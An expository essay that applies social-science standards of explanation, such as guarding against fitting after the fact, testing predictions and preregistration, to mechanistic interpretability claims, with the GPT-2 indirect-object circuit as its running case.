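# Social science standards of explanation applied to claims about the internals of AI models

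## What a claim about a model's internals says, and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It produces internal claims, which are statements that some part of a network represents something or does a certain job. A researcher might claim that one layer of a language model represents the topic of a conversation, or that a handful of components determine which person a pronoun refers to. Such claims are hard to check because the researcher usually sees the behaviour first and looks for an explanation afterwards, and a network has so many parts that the researcher can usually find one.

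Political scientists, economists and psychologists have long faced the same difficulty, and they developed standards to deal with it. They announce hypotheses before seeing results, state their causal assumptions, predict the effects of changes nobody has tried, test explanations against rivals and against chance, and follow rules for choosing cases and repeating studies. Few authors have directly examined whether those standards also suit claims about neural networks.

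### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input, so activations vary with the input. A neuron, in this literature, is a single position in such a list.

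Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Most use a design called the transformer, which passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head working at the end of a sentence can retrieve something that the network computed at the third word. The other main components, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

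Some tools only read activations. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from them. For example, they might record one layer's activations on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and fit a classifier to the pairs. If it does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It splits activations into many rarely active parts, called features, and researchers name each feature after examining the texts that activate it. They use this tool because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and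 colleagues, 2026) later found that ordinary MLP neurons do as well on sparsity, which weakens the case for the extra tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for the internal part and for the thing in the world that the part stands for. Researchers who write "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" are therefore assuming that the two match.

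Other tools change the network and measure what happens. Ablation means switching off or replacing a part, either by setting its output to zero or by substituting its average output over many inputs. Activation patching means replacing an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. Both yield what statisticians call an indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

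m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, m is a score of the output, z is the part under study, z₁ is its natural value, and "do" means the experimenter has forced z to a different value, z₂. A large difference in m means the part matters for that output.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. To test the claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The resulting score, called faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network.

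### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made what was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They studied how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name in a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small is very weak by present standards, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score.

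The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues matched each step to a group of attention heads. Duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) work at the end of the sentence, where they use that record to steer the next group's attention away from John. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. A fourth major group, oddly, pushes against the right answer, and two minor ones help to detect the repetition.

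Working backwards from the output, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's contribution only along its direct route to a chosen destination. They took the replacements from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three late heads sharply reduced the score. To test whether these important heads were also name movers, the team measured their attention and found that, on average, 59% of it went to the right name. They also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

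For the S-inhibition heads, they replaced the heads' output with output from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". The score fell only to −0.99 when the altered sentences reversed just the position of the repeated name, and to 1.77 when they reversed just its identity. The heads apparently pass on more information about the repeated name's position than about its identity.

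Other parts of the explanation had weaker evidence. The team examined the duplicate token heads' attention patterns on random text, but said they had skipped further checks for lack of time. They did not intervene on the MLPs when tracing the circuit, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs above the first layer are knocked out. Removing all three name movers at once lowered the score by only 5%, far less than the team expected, because other heads took over their role. The team added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit, using a cut-off that they called arbitrary.

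The circuit did well on faithfulness. With everything outside it ablated, the score was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which the team reported as 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, did about as well, so the faithfulness test could not show whether the list of parts was complete. The team therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They behaved alike when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But a deliberate search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original score. A third test, of minimality, found that every head made some difference, in a few cases as little as 1%.

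The team also made one real prediction, that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence for step 2 of the algorithm but much weaker evidence for the assignment of heads to steps, and the team conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Later researchers tested the circuit much more rigorously.

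### Four strengths of claim

The claim that a certain head "handles the repeated name" could mean four things, each stronger than the one before: that information about the repeated name is present in the head; that the head affects the model's answer; that the head does a particular job, such as marking the name as a duplicate; or that it does this job as one step in the algorithm above. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates information that a network represents from information it uses, whether a part matters from what role it plays, and the roles of single parts from how the parts are organised.

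A probe can support only the claim that information is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts refusals, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that causes both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

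To claim that a part affects behaviour, a researcher has to intervene. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer matters on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues stop there: the result does not identify *the* refusal mechanism, and it may not extend to new kinds of prompt. (What an ablation proves depends on further assumptions about what else the ablation disturbs.)

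A claim that a part does a particular job needs more evidence than a large effect, because different jobs can produce the same effect. Removing a head that copies names might lower the score, but so might removing a head that only tracks the sentence's grammar. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the part is supposed to perform, then deriving what should change downstream, when it should change, and what should stay the same. The copying test and the swapped-role experiment of 2022 both do this, which is why the evidence on name movers and S-inhibition heads is better than the evidence on duplicate token heads.

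The claim that parts together form an algorithm concerns how the parts' jobs depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice, in which neurons in both halves of the brain hold a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either half can hold the plan alone and restore it in the other, which studying only one half could not have shown. For artificial networks, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The 87% measures only behavioural faithfulness, so two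 different algorithms could both reach it.

A part that passes the weaker tests may still fail the stronger ones, as Quirke (2026) found in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In one of them, Qwen, removing five attention heads badly damaged arithmetic with clock times and did much less harm to other tasks. Task information was readable at the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Researchers commonly label a head on such evidence. But if this head carried the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head carried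 some information about the prompt, but evidently not the operation. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so portable instructions may well exist elsewhere, but a few clear failures are enough to undermine the inference from weak claims to strong ones.

### Why look to social science

Interpretability researchers more often compare themselves with neuroscientists, which makes sense for methods of dissection, but social science has at least as much to offer on standards of evidence, because social scientists face the same temptations. A recession or a revolution has many interacting causes, some of which would have been enough alone, and several plausible stories will fit the record. Networks are like this too, as the backup name movers showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such redundancy makes mechanistic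 stories too easy to find, with incompatible explanations available for one behaviour. In both fields, a clean story is also easier to publish than a list of partial effects. The same paper draws a parallel with the replication crisis, when psychologists and other social scientists discovered that questionable research practices had produced many false positives, and began to reform their methods.

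Writing for sociologists in 1991, the statistician David Freedman argued that no statistical technique can replace the legwork of finding out how the data arose and whether the variables mean what the researcher thinks. The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* applies this standard to claims that an attention head causes a model to be "truthful". It argues that people should check, sample by sample, that the thing measured is truthfulness.

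Networks also differ from societies in three ways that affect how well each social science standard applies to networks. A network can be copied exactly, so any number of researchers can study the same one. They can also run it twice on the same input, once with a part altered and once without, whereas an economist cannot observe the same country in the same year with and without a tax cut.

Researchers can also read every activation. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that they can record any number of neurons without noise, and can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. A political scientist who wants to know why people voted as they did has to ask them, and they may not know or may not say. Even with complete access, though, researchers can know every number in a network and still not know how it works, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress is odd.

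Finally, a single experiment is quick and easy to run. Ablating a head takes a line or two of code and a moment of computing, while a field experiment on schooling can take years. The work does add up, because an exhaustive search needs a separate run for every part, and Joshi and colleagues count the human labour of judging the outputs as a real expense. Still, a researcher can test far more predictions in a week than most social scientists can in a career, but can also try far more versions of an explanation and publish the one that fits.

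## Explanations fitted after the fact

After-the-fact fitting means building or adjusting an explanation to match results already seen, then counting those results as support for it. A researcher who sees that an attention head attends to names can reasonably guess that it copies them. Citing the same attention pattern as evidence for the guess is a mistake, because a different pattern would have led to a different guess. *The Costs of HARKing* illustrates this with the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends he is a good shot.

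A researcher who explores data honestly says that the idea came from the data and still needs a test. Looking at data first is not wrong in itself, and Rubin and Donkin (2022) defend it in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*.

A statistical model overfits when its adjustable parameters match accidents in the data at hand, so that it predicts new data worse. This can happen without anyone making a claim. Fitting an explanation after the fact often produces an overfitted explanation, but it can also produce a true one that nobody has tested yet. It also differs from fraud, which requires an intention to deceive, because most people who fit an explanation to their results believe it.

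### Many possible tests

Suppose a researcher tests for 20 effects, none of which exists, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

When no real effect exists, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, and with 14 tests the chance is more than half. Tests on a single data set usually overlap, which tends to lower these figures, though rarely close to 5%. Readers can allow for this only if they are told about all the tests, rather than just the one that worked and a theory of why it had to work.

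The psychologist Norbert Kerr gave this practice its usual name in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. His survey data suggested that researchers widely practised at least some forms of it and widely considered them inappropriate. He suspected that it did more harm than good, but conceded that the question was open.

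Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, distinguishes between constructing a hypothesis from the results, retrieving one from the published literature after seeing the results, and suppressing one that failed. Rubin concludes that constructing is never acceptable and that retrieving always is. The second conclusion seems too generous. The new data cannot have shaped a published hypothesis, but if the literature offers 20 hypotheses, a researcher who picks the one that fits has the same multiple-testing problem as one who runs 20 tests.

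The problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for every decision about the analysis, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ in advance. In a fishing expedition, the researcher tries many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken focus on a more innocent procedure, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs one test but would have run another if the data had looked different.

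"The Garden of Forking Paths" describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test when the problems concern health care or the military. The researcher can explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis follows sensibly from the theory, and the researcher will truthfully deny having tried many analyses to find a result.

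Gelman and Loken's real cases include a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers found no overall association, but the correlation was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this result became significant only after they dropped two unreliable questions. Gelman and Loken allow that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions depended on the data, so the reported significance level no longer means what it appears to.

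They add that all this would matter much less with large effects, large samples and small measurement errors. Studies of neural networks often meet those conditions, so chance in the data is often a smaller worry there than in psychology. But researchers are still free to choose what to measure and what to call it.

### The charge against rational choice theory

Rational choice theory explains politics by assuming that voters, politicians and other actors pursue their goals efficiently, given what they know. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro attacked its record in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). In an article summarising the book, published in Portuguese as *Teoria da escolha racional e ciência política*, they trace most of the faults to theorists' ambition to build a universal theory of politics. This ambition, they argue, made theorists care more about saving the theory than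 about explaining particular events.

They first criticise post hoc theorising. They quote two practitioners who openly recommended starting from a known regularity and asking what kind of world would have produced it. A theorist who does this can choose the actors' goals (wealth, power, moral satisfaction), their information, their appetite for risk and how heavily they discount the future. With so many choices, the theorist can find a model that yields almost any result. For example, some models implied that the candidates in a two-party system would adopt identical programmes, and others implied that they would diverge.

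The standard example is voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a self-interested citizen should stay at home, yet millions vote. Defenders of the theory answer that voters are maximising their sense of civic virtue. Shapiro complains in *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything* that this answer saves the model by making it banal.

The second complaint is that the predictions are vague. Green and Shapiro describe a game in which two players can split $14 if they agree how. Otherwise, the first player gets $12 and the second gets nothing. In theory the first player should never accept less than $12, and one standard solution gives the players $13 and $1. But when Hoffman and Spitzer ran the game in 1982 and assigned the roles by tossing a coin, every pair split the money equally. A theorist could say that the sum was too small to override a habit of fairness, that the first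 player feared retaliation, that the players misunderstood the game, or that they would have learned with practice. Since nobody had measured the players' preferences and beliefs, the result could not rule out any of these explanations.

Green and Shapiro's third complaint is about arbitrary limits on scope. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that criminal law evolved to maximise wealth, found that this could not explain laws against prostitution and drug use, and kept the theory for the rest of criminal law. Green and Shapiro compare this to a physicist who finds that red apples do not fall and announces that gravity works well for everything else. They accept a limit if it refers to stated conditions, not merely to the cases where the theory happened to fail, and if it has itself survived testing.

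Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, granted that there was a "kernel of truth" in this criticism but rejected most of it. He argued that the bare assumption of rationality is nearly empty, so every modeller has to add goals, information and constraints. If the resulting model conflicts with the evidence, the modeller has probably misdescribed the situation and should revise the model rather than give up on rationality. On the complaint about scope, Johnson replied that to say in advance where an explanation will apply, one needs a theory of which mechanisms operate under which conditions, and this is the kind of general theory that Green and Shapiro distrusted. He added that theories can be judged only against rivals, and that the critics had offered none.

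Cox (1999), in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, replied that the book was better at exposing flaws of method than at showing that the theory had contributed nothing. Cox argued that the theory had distinctive content that evidence had confirmed.

Johnson is surely right that scientists revise failed models, and Green and Shapiro do not deny it. They object that rational choice theorists stopped after revising theirs. A revised model has been fitted to the anomaly, so it needs a new prediction and a comparison with other explanations before the anomaly counts in its favour. Green and Shapiro also anticipated the comparison with physics, where astronomers protected Newton's law by supposing that an unseen body was disturbing a planet. Newton's law had a long record of success that justified the effort, but in their view rational choice theory had no such record.

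Fitted explanations satisfy people easily. In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, Watts (2014) argues that sociologists confuse making behaviour understandable with finding its causes. In daily life, people explain what others do by their intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities. This works well enough when they get quick feedback, but sociologists carry the habit over to settings where they get none. A causal explanation has to specify what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different, and an account can feel natural without doing that.

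Watts reads the history of rational choice theory in these terms. Its early versions made sharp predictions. Under criticism, its advocates gave up one assumption after another, including the maximising of utility, and increasingly judged their explanations by whether they made sense of what had happened. Watts wants sociologists to make predictions instead, and warns that their explanations will become less satisfying. (Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman criticised the argument in *Verstehen for Sociology*, and Watts replied that they had largely misunderstood his claim of a tension between interpretability and causal validity.)

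The same temptation exists in interpretability. Researchers describe attention heads that "move" names or "inhibit" attention, using words that people also use for human actions. Readers understand such a description immediately, and can easily mistake this for evidence that it is correct.

### Whether a prediction counts for more than a fit

Philosophers discuss this question under the name of prediction versus accommodation. To accommodate a fact is to build a theory so that it yields a fact already known. The argument that prediction counts for more runs as follows:

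1. A fact supports a theory to the extent that the fact is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.
2. If a theory is false, a specific prediction made from it will probably fail.
3. If a theory is false but its author built it to match a fact, it will match that fact anyway.
4. So a successful prediction supports a theory more than an accommodated fact does.

The objection to this argument is that a fact supports a theory equally well whether the theory was proposed before or after the fact was known. How likely a theory makes a fact depends on what the theory says, not on when someone proposed it. If two researchers arrived independently at the same theory, one before an experiment and one after, it would be odd if the theory were better supported for the first than for the second. The problem is premise 3, which is about how likely the author was to end up with *some* theory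 that fits, whereas premise 1 is about the support for *this* theory.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober accepted much of this objection in 2004 and defended prediction on narrower grounds. They compared a researcher who fits a curve to all the data with one who fits a curve to part of the data and predicts the rest. A curve with enough adjustable terms will pass through every point, noise included, and such an overfitted curve usually predicts badly. If readers can see the curve and the data, they can penalise the extra terms themselves, and they learn nothing more from the successful prediction. But if they cannot tell how the researcher balanced fit against simplicity, the success is evidence that the researcher did not overfit.

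This seems to settle most of the dispute. The objection holds when readers can see everything that went into building a theory. Readers of published research seldom see the versions the author tried and dropped, so a successful prediction gives them information that a good fit does not.

Northcott, in *Prediction, history and political science*, reaches a similar view from the practice of political science. Many plausible stories can explain why a candidate won, and an analyst who has to commit in advance cannot adjust the story afterwards. Someone who guesses at random between two candidates will be right about one election half the time, but right about five in a row only once in 32 attempts. (Among 32 such guessers, of course, we should expect about one to manage it, so it matters who else was predicting.)

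Northcott thinks there are remedies besides forecasts. An analyst can also look for further evidence that favours one explanation over another, such as interviews with voters or comparisons between districts, as historians routinely do. So evidence can still support an explanation devised after the fact, provided that evidence is something other than the fact that prompted the explanation.

Northcott grants that a fitted model can be tested on past data if those data played no part in fitting it. He still favours forecasts in politics, because good political explanations usually cover only one or a few cases and leave little unused data to test them on. The causes of election results also change from one election to the next. Neither problem arises with a trained network, since its weights stay fixed and a researcher can write new prompts at will. It is therefore easy to test an explanation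 on prompts held back from the analysis, but this offers little protection if the researcher keeps changing the metric until the explanation passes on those prompts too.

### Choices open to someone describing a circuit

Wang and colleagues made many such choices in identifying the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They reported their methods openly, and nothing suggests that they chose them to improve the result. But each choice below had defensible alternatives, and someone who wanted a particular result could have picked among the options to get it.

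The first choice is which prompts to use. A researcher might reasonably drop the sentence templates on which a model does poorly, because the model is not really doing the task there. But those sentences may also be the ones that would have exposed a second mechanism. If the researcher drops them after seeing the circuit fail on them, a claim about indirect objects shrinks to a claim about the sentences where the circuit works.

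The choice of metric can matter even more. On a prompt with the model's average score of 3.56, the odds in favour of the right name over the wrong one are e^3.56, or about 35 to 1, which is a probability of 97% if we consider only those two names. A circuit that kept exactly half the score, 1.78, would have odds of about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A researcher could defend saying that this circuit preserves 50% of the model's performance based on the score, 88% based on the probability, or 100% based on whether it ranks the right name higher.

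The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Setting a head's output to zero may give later parts of the network inputs unlike any in training, which can make the head look more important than it is. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, so a head that recognises their grammar may seem to do nothing. Swapping in the output from one other sentence removes only what differs between the two. A researcher who replaces everything outside a circuit with averages from very similar sentences leaves much of the network's ordinary work in place, which makes the circuit appear more faithful.

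A researcher also has to choose a size cut-off for the circuit. Adding parts tends to raise the faithfulness score, and the whole network scores perfectly by definition, so the researcher can keep adding parts until the score looks good or stop when the diagram looks neat.

Labels are probably the most flexible choice, because researchers usually name a part after watching what it does. In the indirect object circuit, heads that help the right answer have one name, heads that work against it have another, and backup heads have a third. Gelman and Loken found the same freedom in psychology, where one theory can fit opposite results. Researchers can guard against this by testing a label on evidence that did not suggest it. The copying test for the name movers did this, since it could have shown that the label was wrong.

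Four sets of prompts, three metrics, three kinds of ablation and five cut-offs give 180 possible analyses, even before anyone labels the circuit's parts. These analyses overlap too much for the 64% calculation to apply directly, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how the others would have turned out. Announcing the choices in advance would help, as would checking whether the same procedure finds a convincing circuit in a network with random weights.

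### Ad hoc explanations and the explanatory virtues

This freedom has already produced rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and each produced an apparently valid explanation, but with mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

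Their framework distinguishes prediction from accommodation. They define the accuracy of an explanation E as P(x_T | E), the probability E gives to the data it was fitted to, and its fruitfulness as P(x_I | E), the probability E gives to data that were unavailable when E was devised. They count fruitfulness among the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to vary.

The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The story does make a prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, and the prediction is false. But one could also replace any of the characters without changing what the story predicts. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons with no such slack, since each detail does some work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation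 hard to vary if small edits to it can only lower

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc is accuracy and k measures complexity. Suppose both terms are in bits. An exception added to a circuit description might make the observed results eight times more probable, a gain of three bits. If stating the exception takes ten bits, the patched description scores worse than the original.

They also adapt a test for ad hoc additions from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Let H be a hypothesis that someone adds to E to deal with awkward data. It is ad hoc if it makes those data more probable while neither E nor the background theory B gives any evidence for it. They measure the degree as

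P(H) − P(H | E, B).

The team added the backup name movers to explain a surprising ablation result. If researchers already know that networks often contain backups, B makes the hypothesis more probable and the measure is negative, so the addition is acceptable. If the rest of the explanation implies that no other head can copy names, the measure is positive. However, the formula fails to detect arbitrary patches on which E and B have no bearing. For example, "this head ignores names beginning with Q" scores exactly zero, although it is plainly ad hoc by the verbal test.

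In practice, nobody has these probabilities, so researchers would have to estimate them. They would also have to choose a measure of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge is an open question for the field. Both steps add choices that researchers could make after seeing the result. The formulas are more useful for showing what counts against a fitted explanation than for producing a score.

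Current methods do fairly poorly under this framework. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some sparse autoencoder features have little effect on a model's output, so the values of those features are in effect free parameters. Researchers also enlarge the set of features, or let more of them be active at once, without clear justification. Measuring the length of the whole description instead of counting active features limits this somewhat, but does not guarantee that the features affect the model's behaviour.

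Circuit research rates poorly on both fruitfulness and unification, because researchers mostly explain one circuit at a time and give no special credit when two explanations share parts. Shared parts would make it harder to fit an explanation after the fact. Induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text, seem to serve many tasks within one model. A researcher who claims that a head does the same job in ten tasks cannot adjust its label to suit one of them without having to justify the new label for the other nine.

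## Preregistration

A preregistration is a public, dated document in which researchers commit to hypotheses, methods and an analysis before they know the results. It is the most direct remedy for after-the-fact fitting, because nobody can tailor a hypothesis to data that do not exist yet. Much of its value depends on that condition, which is easy to meet for a survey in rural Congo but very hard to meet for a language model that anyone can download.

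### What goes into a plan

Some registrations contain very little. The World Health Organization's minimum list for clinical trials includes the treatment, eligibility rules, target sample size and outcomes, but not the method of analysis (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2013, *Fishing, Commitment, and Communication*). Social scientists usually want a fuller document, called a pre-analysis plan.

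Suppose a team wants to know whether text-message reminders raise turnout. In a bare registration, the team would state only that it will compare turnout between people who got a reminder and people who did not. In a plan, it would add that turnout means a vote in the official records, that people who never opened the message still count as having got one, that the regression will control for age and past voting, and that any result for young voters alone is exploratory. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, suggests that a plan is precise enough if two programmers working from it separately could prepare the main variables without asking questions and get the same answer.

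In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the plan before the researchers collect data, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper however the results turn out. This promise removes much of the motive for finding a positive result, which a preregistered plan alone does not do. The journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013.

### From medicine to political science

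In 2004, twelve medical journals announced that they would consider publishing only trials entered in a public registry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, had 13,153 trials before the announcement and 123,184 by March 2012. Social scientists were much slower to adopt registration. Humphreys and colleagues searched fifteen registries and three leading political science journals and found no sign that political scientists were using registries.

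They use "fishing" to mean letting the decision to report an analysis depend on its result, as when a farmer counts a flock both by heads and by legs (divided by four) and reports the larger number. They simulated data with no real effects and checked how often at least one available analysis was significant, to see how much fishing is still possible after a researcher has committed to a treatment and an outcome.

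With 25 observations and 16 irrelevant control variables to choose from, a researcher could find a significant result 56% of the time. With 100 observations, this fell to 15%. Ten arbitrary ways of splitting 200 observations into two subgroups gave a 40% chance, but larger samples barely reduced it. Choosing where to divide a continuous outcome into "high" and "low" gave a 62% chance at 200 observations, and larger samples increased it. These results suggest that the huge samples available from neural networks don't solve the problem. Selecting a subset of prompts is much like selecting a subgroup, and choosing a cut-off for which heads belong in a circuit is much like choosing one for "high".

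Humphreys and colleagues also tested a very thorough form of registration on their own evaluation of an aid programme in eastern Congo. They took early outcome data, scrambled the record of which villages had taken part, and wrote a complete "mock report" of the meaningless results. Writing it forced them to settle dozens of small matters, such as how to measure inequality in the benefits villagers received. The mock report also let them agree with the aid agencies on what would count as success before anyone knew whether the programme had succeeded.

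But they could not plan the interpretation. Each of 15 hypotheses could come out positive, negative or unclear, giving 3¹⁵ possible patterns, so they would have had to draft over fourteen million reports. They concluded that any account of the overall pattern would be theorising after the fact. Similarly, a researcher studying a circuit can register a test for each head, but an account of how 26 heads work together is an interpretation of a pattern, and few people could write it in advance.

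Their proposal was for registration that does not bind. A third party would host the registry, and researchers could depart from their plans if they disclosed it. It would cover studies that claim to test a hypothesis on data the researchers do not yet have. The main benefit, they argued, is that readers can tell real tests from explorations. Let q be the share of tested claims that are true, p_T the chance that the planned test comes out positive when the claim is true, and p_F the chance that it does so when the claim is false. Among positive results that follow the plan, the share that are false is

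(1 − q)p_F / (q p_T + (1 − q)p_F).

With Humphreys and colleagues' illustrative values of q = 0.5, p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.05, about 6% of positive results from the planned analysis are false. They then suppose that researchers who get a negative result abandon the plan and search for a positive one, succeeding half the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Of the positive results found this way, 79% would be false. Without a registry, readers see both kinds of result without knowing which is which.

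### Two opposite stories from Sierra Leone

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012), a development economics paper, demonstrates what a plan prevents. It evaluates GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), an aid programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants worth about $100 per household and pressed them to include women and young people in decisions. The study covered 236 villages, randomly assigned to receive the programme or not. The team agreed on a list of hypotheses with the project's staff in October 2005, before the project began. They archived a detailed plan in August 2009, after the follow-up survey but before analysing any of the data.

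The researchers measured 334 outcomes and, following the plan, combined the outcomes for each hypothesis into an average effect. The programme improved local public goods, such as schools and latrines, and brought some economic gains. It had no detectable effect on how villages governed themselves. When the researchers later offered every village vouchers for building materials, 52% of programme villages used them, compared with 54% of the others. Of 82 outcomes about the inclusion of women and young people, seven were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance alone. Four of the seven were favourable and three were unfavourable.

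Casey and colleagues then used the same data to show two opposite conclusions they could have written up without a plan. In one version, GoBifo had weakened village institutions. People in programme villages were 11 percentage points less likely to report that everyone had an equal say over a tarpaulin the researchers had donated, their villages were 12 points less likely to be able to show the tarpaulin, and they were 4 points less likely to have voted in local elections. The researchers could have explained this by saying that compulsory meetings had worn people out. In the other version, GoBifo had strengthened institutions. Villages were 14 points more likely to take minutes at meetings and 25 points more likely to store building materials in a public place, and more women belonged to women's groups. The explanation could have been that practice in democracy had created new habits. Both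 versions are readable, and someone who saw only one would not suspect the other.

BITSS's *A pre-analysis plan example* adds that an unregistered World Bank evaluation of the same programme found more positive effects, although it is hard to tell whether selective reporting explains the difference.

Casey and colleagues departed from their plan while writing the article by adding a twelfth hypothesis, on whether the project had been carried out properly. They built it from outcomes already in the plan and reported significance levels with and without it, so readers could ignore the addition. They credit the economist David Neumark with what was, to their knowledge, the first plan of this kind in economics. Before the data became available, Neumark specified how he would estimate the effects of the 1996 and 1997 changes to the American minimum wage.

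### Whether plans improve research

The evidence that published results can be unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that preregistration makes them more reliable. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating published studies. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. These results persuaded many psychologists that they needed preregistration, but they do not show that preregistration works. Some replications may also have failed by chance or because circumstances had changed.

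The most striking evidence for preregistration comes from registered reports. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they doubt. The results for ordinary preregistration are less encouraging. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered group. Vaccaro nevertheless cites work by van den Akker and colleagues as a sign that the reforms are succeeding.

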